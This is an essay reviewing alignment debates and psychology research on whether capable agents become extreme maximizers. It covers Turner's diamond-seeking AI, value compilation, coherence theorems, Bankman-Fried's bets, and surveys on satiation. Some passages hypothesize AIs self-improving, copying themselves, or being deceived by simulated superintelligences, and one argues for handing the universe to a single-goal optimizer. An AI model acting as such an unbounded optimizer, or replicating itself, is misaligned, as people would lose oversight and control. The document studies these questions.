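If she meets no trap, she faces only the milder, regressional form of Goodhart's law. The winning plan is worth on average half what it seems to be, but its real worth still grows from row to row. A correspondent told Turner that people have to live with the curse and should keep choosing the plan that looks best.

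Turner replied that a small error is not the same as a maximal one. When he picks one of three research projects, he may pass over the best because he felt grumpy while thinking about it. He loses something by this, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him. The traps stand for maximal errors. Someone can ignore them when comparing three plans at a time, but will probably pick one when comparing a million.

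### Deciding what to think about

People score the plans that occur to them and also decide what to think about next. Turner argues that the same values influence this decision.

His diamond-making AI could spend its time improving its methods of synthesis. It could also search so widely that it ends up simulating hostile superintelligences, and one of them might persuade it that the simulation will produce a huge number of diamonds. The AI would give that plan the highest possible score if it thought it through, but it must first choose to do so. It can predict that the simulation would fool it and yield few diamonds, so it gives that choice a low score and goes back to improving its synthesis. Similarly, someone who knows she always buys from door-to-door salesmen may do best not to open the door.

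Turner expects reflective agents with almost any values to reason like this, because fooling yourself makes it harder to get nearly anything you might care about. The boy who cares only about his mother's verdict is the exception, since a plan that tricks his model of her gives him what he wants. Turner accepts that a trap the AI meets by accident may still work on it, but liking diamonds gives it no reason to look for such traps.

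Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, suggested that a person can distrust her own judgment because she is loyal to some ideal version of her values, which her judgment only approximates. If someone suggests that she search as widely as possible and do whatever she rates highest, she can judge that this is a bad plan by the ideal standard. Turner accepts that people can behave this way, but he thinks further contextual values can explain the distrust without an ideal. The difference could matter for moderation, because an ideal standard would give a more capable person something to maximize, whereas contextual values would not.

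### When the search widens

According to Turner, people can ignore extreme errors in everyday thinking because the plans they consider lie far from any trap. That is surely true of the baker, but the first row of the table shows that she would be safe whatever her values were. A reflective person and a reckless one who each compare three plans would each pick a trap about three times in a million decisions. That people seldom fool themselves catastrophically is therefore weak evidence that their values keep them safe.

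Turner had sketched his diamond-making agent in computer code. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes, adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it can find no improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary optimizer with a built-in judge, and he asked what made it different. He agreed that replacing the step that generates changes with a search for the highest-scoring plan would turn up more traps, but he attributed this to the new search method, since the part that evaluates plans would be unchanged. On this account, the same value is safe with a narrow search and dangerous with a wide one, as the pessimist reading predicts.

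Turner replied that a mind's values can't be neatly separated from the way it comes up with plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, and they also think of different plans, because years of caring about different things have trained their imaginations. An agent that has always cared about diamonds has had little practice at attacking its own judgment, so it seldom thinks of doing so. Turner also compared his agent to the standard method for training neural networks, which improves a network in small steps and does not reliably find the best network possible. He admitted that he was still somewhat confused about how to define the distinction he wanted.

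If he is right about imagination, it matters how a person comes to search more widely. Someone who spends a century learning her trade will think of more plans, and her values will have shaped them. If she instead buys a machine that lists a million plans and ranks them by her stated preferences, her values won't have shaped the plans themselves, and only her reflection can keep her from choosing a top-ranked plan that is a trap.

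Another commenter made a related complaint about the contrast between agents that really care and agents that chase evaluations. The commenter argued that an agent is kept safe by separate features that come in degrees, such as searching close to familiar plans and predicting its own reactions well. If so, a gain in capability could strengthen some of these features and weaken others.

Turner anticipates the worry about wider search and has an imaginary version of Nate Soares, an alignment researcher far more pessimistic than he is, raise it. The imaginary Soares objects that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options, so the curse should come back. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds will not want to get "smart" in a way that leads it to delude itself, since that would mean fewer diamonds.

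The numbers in the table partly support him. If the person knows how common traps are and how much harm they do, she should stop after about 230 plans, even if looking at more takes no effort. Beyond that number, each extra plan adds more risk than it is likely to add in quality. Her restraint then comes from wanting things to go well, and she would still stop there however many more plans she could consider.

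But she has to know how common traps are. If she believes they are one in a billion when they are really one in a million, she will compare about 150,000 plans and pick a trap roughly one time in seven. Even if she recognizes 99% of traps in time to avoid them, comparing a hundred times as many plans brings back the original risk. Her foresight therefore has to improve as she searches more widely. Turner's argument gives her a motive to improve it but doesn't guarantee that she will succeed.

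Shah similarly suspected that several people, given the power to edit their own brains, would lack the caution to avoid destroying themselves. Turner's imaginary Soares likewise complains that an AI that keeps improving itself still has to solve the alignment problem for its successors. Turner concedes this, but thinks the AI would have advantages that human designers lack. One advantage raised in the discussion is that an AI can make exact copies of itself instead of risking a redesigned successor, an option that a person editing her own brain doesn't have.

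### The house he stays away from

Turner describes a man who is kind and considerate except in one vacation home, where he becomes angry and abusive toward his wife every time they visit. Turner argues that the man does not need good impulses in every situation. As long as he is somewhere else and knows how he behaves in that house, he will avoid it and try to get rid of the anger.

The defence depends on his knowing the pattern. If he has never noticed it, or blames the weather, he will book the house again next summer, though his values may be the same and only his understanding of himself different. He presumably learned the pattern from at least one terrible visit, which his wife had to endure.

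A large gain in capability may put someone in a situation she has never experienced. If she is about to become immensely rich or take absolute power, for example, she cannot draw on a memory of how it changed her. She can read about people who have experienced it, which helps if she is willing to believe she is like them. Other people can also help, as the man's wife can by refusing to go. But if he gained so much power over her that she could not refuse, his self-knowledge would be the only safeguard left.

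Charles Foster, whose comment Turner quotes, pointed out that context can also work the other way, because a good influence in one situation may be missing from another where one would want it. A critic applied this to the hard-working boy by imagining him on a tropical island during a pandemic, where his lessons are videos he can put off indefinitely and his grandmother bakes him cakes and never scolds him. Few of the situations that used to make him work are left. The critic thought the boy could cope by making hard work a conscious goal, and saw this as a step toward a single unified goal.

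One commenter questioned the claim that values are robust, and was not convinced that behaviour changes smoothly as a value gets stronger. At some point, a small increase in the liking for candy might suddenly make killing everyone and taking their candy look attractive. Turner wasn't convinced that behaviour changes smoothly either. He called such sudden shifts a key source of danger and said he wanted to find out which changes produce them.

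The danger is easy to miss in everyday life. Suppose two people both dislike stealing with a strength of 50, but one values each box of candy at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. If they could steal ten boxes, the candy would be worth 4 to the first and 6 to the second, so both would refuse. If they could steal a hundred boxes and disliked it no more than before, the candy would be worth 40 to the first, who would still refuse, and 60 to the second, who would steal it. Until such a theft became possible, anyone who checked whether they liked candy in the normal way would conclude that both were ordinary, honest people.

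## A person who turns many values into one

Thane Ruthenis, the alignment researcher and critic who sent the hard-working boy to a tropical island, thinks a capable and reflective person would eventually turn all her values into conscious goals, settle the conflicts between them and end up with one consistent goal. If she then pursued that goal everywhere and without limit, her earlier moderation would have been temporary. This is the strongest theoretical case for the pessimist reading, because thinking harder about her own values would be enough to cause the change.

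### Minds with one fixed goal

Much of the vocabulary comes from *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose every capacity serves one goal that nothing inside it can revise. It may come to understand that its goal was naive, but it still has no wish to change it.

According to nostalgebraist, people neither have this structure nor want it. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, at thirty. A wrapper-mind would use all its abilities at thirty to pursue the idea of a spaceship it had at eight. Even a parent's "unconditional" love has conditions, though the parent may notice them only when imagining a machine that replaces the child's mind with Napoleon's. People keep learning what the world contains, so they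 have to be able to revise what they care about.

This describes people well, but a goal can be open to revision and still be extreme. In the comments on the essay, Donald Hobson imagined an AI that maximizes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, then maximizes staples. Being able to change its goal doesn't make it any safer. Someone could likewise give her whole life to chess at twenty and to a political cause at forty. A goal can also be fixed without being extreme, as with a thermostat that always stops heating at 20 degrees. A pessimist can therefore accept all of nostalgebraist's examples and still expect capable people to go to extremes.

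### From urges to principles

Ruthenis agrees that people are not wrapper-minds, but he thinks they can act like them because their general problem-solving ability works on almost any goal. Someone planning how to catch a train reasons for a few minutes much as a wrapper-mind would. If she badly wanted to earn her first million, she could keep this up for years, as far as her willpower allowed. Most people don't keep it up, and Ruthenis suggests, in a concession to the optimists, that they value some of their inconsistency for its own sake, as part of being human.

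Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes how a mind might get from scattered urges to one goal, a process he calls value compilation. The mind starts with a large stock of learned rules, much like Turner's candy rules. Its problem-solving ability develops later and has no direct access to the rules, because they are habits, not statements. So the person has to infer them from her own behavior. She notices when she tends to do something, imagines other situations to see how she would react, and guesses what the habit usually achieves. If two habits seem to serve the same purpose, she adopts the purpose as her value and stops caring about the habits, except as means to it.

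Ruthenis gives the example of a vain man who grew up rich and likes expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection he decides that what he values is status, and he would then happily swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. Similarly, a woman who recoils from murder may decide that what she dislikes is people dying. She might then be willing to kill a serial killer, which her original aversion would have ruled out.

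Ruthenis's main reason for turning many values into one is that a person with scattered urges works against herself, undoing her own work. Checking a long list of rules before acting is also slow, and rules about familiar things don't help in unfamiliar places. Someone who had absorbed only the norms of one small culture wouldn't know how to act among aliens, while someone who wanted to satisfy other people's preferences would at least know what to ask.

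Fear of spiders shows the difference compilation makes. Suppose a woman feels this fear only when she sees or pictures a spider. She accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house without imagining the night in detail, and wakes up with a spider on her nose. Next time, she will feel the fear before she decides. If she had already worked out that she wants to avoid spiders, and had made a habit of checking her plans for them, she would have realized that abandoned houses have spiders and turned down the first bet.

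One commenter objected that the old fear still controls her behavior, because something has to make her care when she checks a plan and finds spiders. The commenter may be right about the mechanism, but the fear used to affect a few moments of her life and now affects every plan she makes, so the value no longer depends on context.

How far she goes depends on what she thinks the fear was for. If she thinks it was for keeping spiders away from her, a clean bedroom is enough. If she decides that the world should contain as few spiders as possible, she could work at it for the rest of her life. Both principles are consistent and fit her history of screaming. Ruthenis allows for both kinds, saying that a planner might conclude that some quantity should be as high as possible, or only that it should be above a certain number. In his formal model, each goal consists of a feature of the world and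 a target for it, and the urge to act grows as the feature moves away from the target, much as a thermostat responds to temperature. Taken literally, the model describes a person who wants a number of things kept near their targets, although she might put a great deal of effort into making sure that nothing ever disturbed them.

The outcome also depends on the order of events. Ruthenis describes someone who enjoys looking at spiders, enjoys reading about their biology, and wants to flee when one is near. In a country with few spiders, she compiles the first two tendencies into "I like spiders". Then she moves somewhere full of them and gets a shock. She may settle on liking spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it conflicts with a principle she has already adopted. If she had grown up among spiders, she would probably have concluded that they are quite interesting but upset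 her.

According to Ruthenis, no human has finished compiling their values, and some may never finish. He can't see how to merge a taste in fruit with an opinion about the Oxford comma, so a person might still end up with several values, only fewer than before. A person can also take a compiled value apart. A smoker who cares about her health might realize that she smokes to relax and feel cool, and buy a stylish fidget toy instead. Others choose to stop partway and accept some inconsistency, which is how Ruthenis explains people who live by strict moral rules. Some people skip the work by adopting an ideology that offers ready-made answers, and their final goal may then have little to do with the urges they started from.

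### Why give up the values you started with

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a similar process in *Value systematization* (2023). People systematize their values when they come to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader, as physicists did with Newton's mechanics after relativity. They have to weigh simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the wish to keep the values they already have. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as everyone else but end up with a single principle, which at the extremes demands things that other people find appalling. Ngo therefore thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

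These people are a minority, and even they don't systematize everything. Ngo points out that people rarely feel the urge to systematize their taste in food. Someone who likes both olives and custard doesn't look for a principle that explains both. He also describes the reverse process, in which a general goal becomes more specific, as when a person who wanted a successful career comes to care about one particular ambition.

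Gaining power could start this process. Ngo mentions a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what she wants to do with power only after she wins the election. Until then, she has little reason to settle the conflicts among her values, because she can't act on the result.

Ruthenis had earlier proposed nearly the same model, but by the time Ngo published his, Ruthenis no longer found the usual explanations for it convincing. Suppose a person values three things for their own sake and discovers a fourth that would account for all of them. It's unclear why she would start caring about the fourth. She might use it as a shortcut, but she would keep checking that it still served the original three. Ngo replied that the original values often give no definite answer. Someone with a rule against killing may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from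 five people to one, and wrong to push one person into its path. She may also think there is no moral difference between using a lever and using her hands. She can't keep all of these beliefs.

Ruthenis now prefers an explanation that is less helpful to the pessimist. A woman who loves Alice and Bob and has to plan on the scale of nations may find that she can help them most by improving the economy. She should keep wanting a better economy for their sake. But people forget why they wanted things, and after years of thinking about economies she may come to care about humanity in general. Ruthenis thinks an ideal agent would never forget. If he is right, systematization is partly a human failing, and a person with a better memory and more insight into herself would do less of it. Ngo agreed that forgetting probably plays a part, but thought the need for definite answers matters more.

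### Building an optimizer instead of becoming one

A person could also keep all her values and hand the world over to a machine with a single goal. Vladimir Nesov drew this distinction in reply to nostalgebraist. He accepts that human values are not like a wrapper-mind's, but he expects it would be good for people to eventually build wrapper-minds and let them manage the universe. In his view nothing else is as good at achieving goals, including humanity's, so never building one would waste most of what the universe has to offer. Similarly, the baker could tell a tireless manager to maximize profits and still go home at three, as always. Her moderate habits would no longer limit what the business did.

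Pope doubted that maximizing on behalf of humans would look like this. He suspected that people judge the mathematics by its most alarming examples, such as a machine that maximizes only paperclips. For humans, he expected "a negotiated equilibrium across our entire distribution over diverse values", in which no single value counts as what they really wanted. Another commenter, interstice, thought that a civilization of humanlike minds bargaining with one another might end up behaving exactly as some wrapper-mind would, but would still be safer to build. A small mistake in the design of the bargainers would probably lead to a decent bargain anyway, while one in a wrapper-mind's goal could destroy everything of value.

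Negotiation keeps any one value from crowding out the others, but it doesn't make any of them satiable. The same was true of the agent who divided its time equally among ten wants.

### What inconsistency costs

Nesov wrote that consistent decision-making seems to imply wrapper-minds, and Turner asked him why. The usual argument for this relies on a money pump, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that leaves her worse off than when she started.

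Suppose the baker wins a weekend in Rome. When she compares Rome with Lisbon, she thinks of the sea and prefers Lisbon. When she compares Lisbon with Oslo, she thinks of the crowds and prefers Oslo. When she compares Oslo with Rome, she thinks of the food and prefers Rome. She would pay €10 each time to swap for the city she prefers. A travel agent swaps her Rome ticket for Lisbon, then Lisbon for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome, and charges her €10 for each swap. She now has the ticket she began with and €30 less, and after a hundred such rounds she has lost €3,000.

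Her trouble comes from values that depend on context, so the argument is relevant to the optimist reading. To stop losing money, she has to break the circle, perhaps by ranking Lisbon first, Rome second and Oslo last. But this only puts three cities in order and doesn't make her want more weekends away.

The argument for a single goal requires more than preferences that don't run in circles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and its preferences must not run in circles. If it prefers one option to another, it must still do so when the same chance of some third option is mixed into both. Finally, no outcome can be so good or so bad that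 even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Alignment researchers often claim that such theorems show that anyone who fails to maximize expected utility is open to exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Money pumps are separate arguments that depend on assumptions about how a person handles a series of trades.

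Thornley thinks completeness is the condition a sensible agent could most easily fail. A woman offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album may have no preference between them, yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it. But she may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

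A trader could try to exploit this gap in her preferences. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, because in each trade she prefers neither option. She now has the egg again but has lost the dollar. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. This never goes against her preferences, because she didn't prefer the egg alone to the album. If her definite preferences aren't circular and she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, this policy protects her from every money pump that targets incompleteness.

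Critics answered that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. The policy also makes her later choices depend on her earlier ones, so after enough trades she might behave almost as if she had ranked everything. Still, a clever person can apparently leave some of her values unranked without ruining herself, which the pessimist's argument requires to be impossible.

Rohin Shah raises a different objection in a post listed with Thornley's on the AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page. He points out that any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can assign value to entire histories of the world. A man who spends his life in an armchair is maximizing a function that ranks that life above all others. We therefore can't predict that a consistent person will go to extremes unless we know what she values.

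### A consistent goal can have a stopping point

Suppose a woman finishes compiling her values and meets all four conditions. She has four wants. Three are like agent A's, with a satiation point of 12 units, and the fourth is like agent B's, with no satiation point. She divides what she has so that the last unit spent on each want does the same amount of good.

| Units she can spend | Each of the three satiable wants gets | The fourth want gets | Share going to the fourth |
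|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 25% |
| 53 | 11 | 20 | 38% |
| 135 | 11.8 | 100 | 74% |
| 1,036 | 11.98 | 1,000 | 97% |

She looks perfectly balanced with 40 units and fanatical about the fourth want with 1,036, although only the number of units has changed. Her other three wants are no less satisfied, since she gives them nearly all the units they can use. If the fourth want were like the other three, she would be just as consistent but would have no use for a forty-ninth unit.

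Whether a consistent person goes to extremes therefore depends on whether at least one of her values has no satiation point. Compilation can create such a value by merging narrow wants that have stopping points into a broad one that doesn't. The vain man could have had enough cars and enough pillows, but he will never have enough status if somebody can always buy a bigger yacht. Similarly, someone who generalizes from helping her friends to relieving suffering everywhere replaces a wish she could satisfy with one that, for practical purposes, she can't. This seems a better argument for the pessimist than the money pump, though it applies only to people who generalize in that direction.

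### People who try to do the most good

One of Ruthenis's opponents bet that few children who learn not to kill and to be a good friend later abandon those values for an ideology, even if they take up philosophy. The opponent suggested that many wear "utilitarianism as attire" and keep making decisions by their old habits. Ruthenis answered that this describes people who don't take their ideologies seriously, and that effective altruists try to take theirs seriously.

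Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's leading funders, warns that this aim is dangerous. To maximize something is to put everything else aside for it, which he calls a terrible idea unless you are sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists can't be sure, and they disagree even about whether a more populous future would be better or worse. Karnofsky also expects that anyone who derived every action from such a goal would be a bad friend, because he doubts that calculation can replace all the habits that make people decent.

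Yet Karnofsky thought the movement mostly avoided these dangers. Its members sounded more "maximizy" than they were. They typically took a job at an organization with an unusually valuable mission, gave away an unusual amount of money, perhaps stopped eating meat, and otherwise lived as they would have anyway. He thought this was because most of them are reasonable people with the same broad mixture of values as everyone else.

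This is decent evidence for the optimist reading. These people had thought about their values far more than most, and many had accepted a theory that told them to maximize, yet they still lived moderately. But a reader who replied to Karnofsky listed other things that pull members toward moderation. Some are values, such as wanting a family life and feeling the force of ordinary morality. Others are social, including the wish to be liked and the fear of embarrassing the movement or of being wrong in a way nobody else would share. A great increase in power might remove the social pressures while leaving the values in place. Most members had also never had the means to do anything very extreme.

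### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried did have the means, having made billions of dollars after founding the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He said he would give most of the money away. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), he agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who was interviewing Bankman-Fried, asked whether he would keep playing a double-or-nothing game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. According to Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), Bankman-Fried agreed to, provided the new Earth was in a separate universe, since people might otherwise have settled it eventually anyway. Cowen suggested that continuing to play would lead to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried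 answered that it might instead lead to an existence of enormous value.

| Bets | Chance that anything is left | Earths, if anything is left | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about a million | 1.49 |

The chance of surviving ten bets is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about one in 840. But each bet raises the average by 2%, so someone who thinks that a thousand Earths are exactly a thousand times as good as one should always play again.

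Consistency doesn't require anyone to think that. The first bet is worth taking only if two Earths are more than about 1.96 times (1/0.51) as good as one. A person who thinks the second Earth would add 90% as much value as the first should refuse to play, and her preferences can be just as consistent as his. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Sarah Constantin asks whether people who dislike this kind of gambling should reject the idea that value rises in proportion to money, or reject formal decision-making altogether. In Cowen's game, rejecting proportional value is enough to justify refusing the bet.

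Altruists can defend valuing money in proportion to its amount more easily than other people can. A tenth million does little for its owner, but it might help about as many strangers as the first did. Bankman-Fried's stated goal was therefore much like the fourth want in the earlier table, except that its returns hardly diminished.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 (80,000 Hours, *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good*, 2022). Six days later 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, wrote that it no longer endorsed its portrayal of Bankman-Fried as a positive example. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky wrote that the part of his own essay about avoiding the dangers would now be less reassuring.

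Bankman-Fried's conduct does little to support the pessimist's prediction, because he is only one man and the fraud makes it hard to interpret. A person who deceives his customers may also deceive an interviewer, so his answers are weak evidence of his motives. His theory may have led him to take wild risks, or he may have already liked such risks and adopted a theory that justified them. Ambition, overconfidence and the wish to hide earlier losses could have produced much the same behavior in someone who knew nothing of utilitarianism. He may also have lacked restraint from other people, since he told Cowen that a company needs one person who makes the final call. And people know of him because of the disaster, while the many effective altruists who held similar views and kept their promises attract little attention.

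Even if he meant everything he said, his case doesn't show what happens when a moderate person gains power. Cowen imagined him at fourteen, arguing with his mother about trolley problems. If he was already a utilitarian by then, he had chosen his one goal long before he had the money to pursue it.

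## How much people want when more is on offer

Psychologists have asked thousands of people how much of a good thing they would choose if they could have any amount. Most named a limit, as the optimist reading predicts. But in one set of laboratory experiments, people who could earn treats easily kept earning them long after they had more than they could use.

### Ideal lives without constraints

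In 2018 Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested what they call the maximization principle, the assumption that people would want the highest possible level of anything good if nothing stood in their way. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine places, including the United States, Russia, Peru and Japan. For a second survey they recruited 6,874 people in 27 countries and analyzed the answers of the 5,650 who lived in the right country and passed an attention check. (The abstract gives 6,239 for the second survey. The figure of over 8,000 in the University of Bath's press release seems to add the two surveys together.)

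People chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. The averages mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people wanted 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten wanted 100 for happiness.

The wording probably explains part of that difference, because a score of 100 for happiness meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone who wants to be able to grieve for her father has to choose a lower number, even if she would like every ordinary day to be as happy as possible. Her choice fits the optimist's idea that values depend on context. But a scale that ends at 100 can't show whether anyone's wants are unlimited.

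The questions about intelligence and lifespan had no upper limit. The average ideal IQ was about 123 in the first survey and between 125 and 128 in the second. Hornsey, in an essay for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, put the typical answer at about 130. The survey showed people a diagram that labeled 130 "above average intelligence" and 160 "exceptionally gifted", so many may have just picked a label. An IQ of 130 is also higher than it may sound, because IQ scores rank people against one another and only about one person in 44 reaches 130. The answers therefore measure how far above other people the participants wanted to be, and are little evidence of whether anyone would turn down the tenfold gain in intelligence that Shah imagined for his friend.

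People were first asked to assume that they would age normally, and their median desired lifespan was 90 years. The median rose to 120 when they were then asked to imagine a pill that gave them eternal youth. Only 29.3% of people in the first survey wrote that they would like to live forever.

*A Failure of the Imagination when it comes to Human Longevity* (2018), a post on Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longer lives, makes the obvious objection that the limits people name reflect a failure of imagination. A woman of 40 who answers "120" is predicting that in eighty years, still young and healthy, she will be ready to die. If she would want another year on every birthday, then she wants to live forever but doesn't know it.

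The medians for individual countries also suggest that people were guessing. With the pill, the median in Peru was 150 years in the first survey and 500 in the second. In China it fell from about 200 to 120. Answers based on a settled preference would probably vary less, although the two surveys reached different people and one more "Forever" can move a median from one round number to the next.

Hornsey suggests in the SPSP essay that the participants were being more rational than modest, because they correctly sensed that too much of a good thing spoils a life. He mentions Greek myths with the same moral, including that of Tithonus, who received eternal life but kept aging. That story is a good reason to answer "90" to the first question, but it gives no reason to refuse the pill.

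### Culture, wealth and ideals for society

Hornsey and his colleagues expected more moderate answers from people in cultures shaped by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism. They call these cultures holistic because the traditions teach that good and bad depend on each other, that everything changes and that a person is part of a larger whole. People in holistic cultures did choose lower ideals for themselves, averaging 74, compared with 80 elsewhere, in the first survey and 72, compared with 78, in the second. With the pill of eternal youth, their median ideal lifespan was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere.

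People in the Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by this definition, chose some of the highest ideals. So a general Asian habit of avoiding the ends of a scale doesn't explain the result. But the researchers didn't measure holistic thinking directly, so something else about these countries could be responsible.

South Korea had the lowest average ideals in the second survey, at 64, and Hong Kong and Japan were also near the bottom. All three are rich and technologically advanced, so wealth and technology don't inevitably make people's ideals less moderate. Within countries, though, people who thought their income was above average chose slightly higher ideals, while education made no difference.

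*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) found something similar across 49 countries, where only about 15% of some 13,000 people put ideal happiness at the maximum. About a quarter did not want to be happier than they were, although they could have been happier. People in richer countries set higher ideals, even allowing for how satisfied they already were. All these comparisons are between different people, rather than between the same person before and after a large gain in wealth.

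Ideals for society matter too, because someone with great power can impose hers on everyone else. Hornsey and his colleagues asked about nine social qualities, including morality, equality of opportunity, ambition and technological progress. In 25 of the 27 countries, people's ideals for society were more moderate than their ideals for themselves, while in Japan and Singapore the two were almost equal. This gap may reflect the questions more than the people, because the personal and social lists share only one quality, freedom, and "absolute ambition in all things" appeals less than complete health. Holistic and other cultures did not differ reliably in what they wanted for society.

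### A lottery with no catch

The researchers also asked people for their ideal income, but discarded the answers because some participants seemed to have given weekly or monthly pay. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked about money in a better way in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. They told 7,860 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and then choose a prize in an imaginary lottery.

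The lottery prizes began at $10,000 and went up tenfold each time to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every lottery had the same odds. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that the researchers wanted to stop people from thinking about the long hours, risks or crimes it might take to get so much money.

In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. For a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, $1 million comes to $25,000 a year. The share who chose the maximum ranged from 8% to 39%. The United States was an exception, with most people wanting at least €95 million, according to *So you want to be very rich?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service.

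This is close to a direct test of satiation, because the lottery offers another $90 million for free. Agent B, who never has enough, would take it, and agent A would not. If people meant what they said, most of them are like A about money.

Respondents may have read "How much do you want in your ideal life?" as asking how much they would want to live on. Someone who wants to live on $10 million could still take $100 billion and give the rest to hospitals, and anyone who cares about strangers has a reason to do so. In a stricter test, researchers would tell respondents that the ticket they had just chosen could pay ten times as much, and ask whether they would refuse the larger amount.

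Great wealth also brings troubles, such as begging relatives, kidnappers, and children who never learn to work. The lottery removed only the difficulty of getting the money. Some of these reasons for refusing would weaken as a person became more capable, because she could hire guards and advisers, but a dislike of being so much richer than her friends might not weaken at all.

Unfamiliar amounts are also hard to imagine. Someone who spends a dollar every second would get through $10 million in about four months, but $100 billion would take more than 3,000 years. Few people work that out before answering a survey. They may choose $10 million because it is the largest sum they can picture spending. If so, they might want more once they were used to being rich.

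### Wants that grow with income

The economist Richard Easterlin argued in *Income and Happiness* (2001) that people's material aspirations grow along with their incomes over a lifetime. People fail to foresee this because they assume they will always want what they want now. If Easterlin is right, the lottery answers are sincere but poor predictions. The baker who thinks $10 million would give her an ideal life is judging by what she wants now, as the owner of one shop.

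An American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991 asked people which of ten goods, such as a vacation home, a second car and travel, they had and which they wanted. According to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Easterlin and his colleagues found in the answers that people kept wanting about two more goods than they had, however much their incomes rose.

Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same survey. They included all 11,865 people, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups, and they used reported incomes, whereas some of the earlier work had used education as a proxy. About a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and those with higher incomes had fewer on average. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, according to Bain, though the share who wanted wealth rose between the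 1970s and the 1990s.

The new analysis weakens the claim that everyone always wants more, but it does less to weaken the idea that wants grow. A person who owns all ten goods can't report an unfulfilled want for any of them, even if she is saving for something not on the list. Easterlin also held that people with higher incomes are happier than others at any given time. His claim was about what happens to the same people as they grow richer, and a comparison between rich and poor can't settle that.

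Bain complains that journals resisted the paper because unlimited wants are a founding assumption of economics. Yet one editor, an economics professor, had told Bain and his coauthors that very few economists seriously believe in "literal non-satiation". The literal version is what matters for the question of moderation.

Research on happiness gives the pessimist some support. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries, and found no income above which well-being stops rising. Well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, as in agent B's curve, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. But people don't always want what would make them happier, and someone could turn down money that would have made her a little happier.

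Wants may also rise because rising wants are useful. *The pursuit of happiness*, a reinforcement learning study, suggests that getting used to what one has and comparing it with what others have help an agent behave adaptively. Both tendencies could therefore be deeply rooted in people. If so, a satiation point someone names today will move once she has passed it, possibly without her deciding to change her values.

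### Chocolates for noise

In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues investigated what people do when getting more becomes easy. This is hard to study outside the laboratory, because someone who works long hours may be saving for retirement or may like her job. The researchers designed their experiments to remove such reasons.

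Participants each sat at a computer with a headset for two five-minute periods. In the first, they could listen to pleasant piano music or press a key to interrupt it with a noise like wood being sawed. The noises earned them chocolates, which they could eat only in the second period, and they had to leave behind any they didn't eat. *Overearning* (2013), a post on Deric Bownds' MindBlog, quotes the instructions, in which the researchers explained all this in advance and told participants that their only aim was to make themselves as happy as possible.

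High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), the high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, leaving more than half uneaten. The low earners earned only 2.5, fewer than the high earners chose to eat, and did not overearn in the same way.

To check whether the high earners had wanted to eat more but lost their appetite, the researchers described the procedure to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The most common answer was four, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*.

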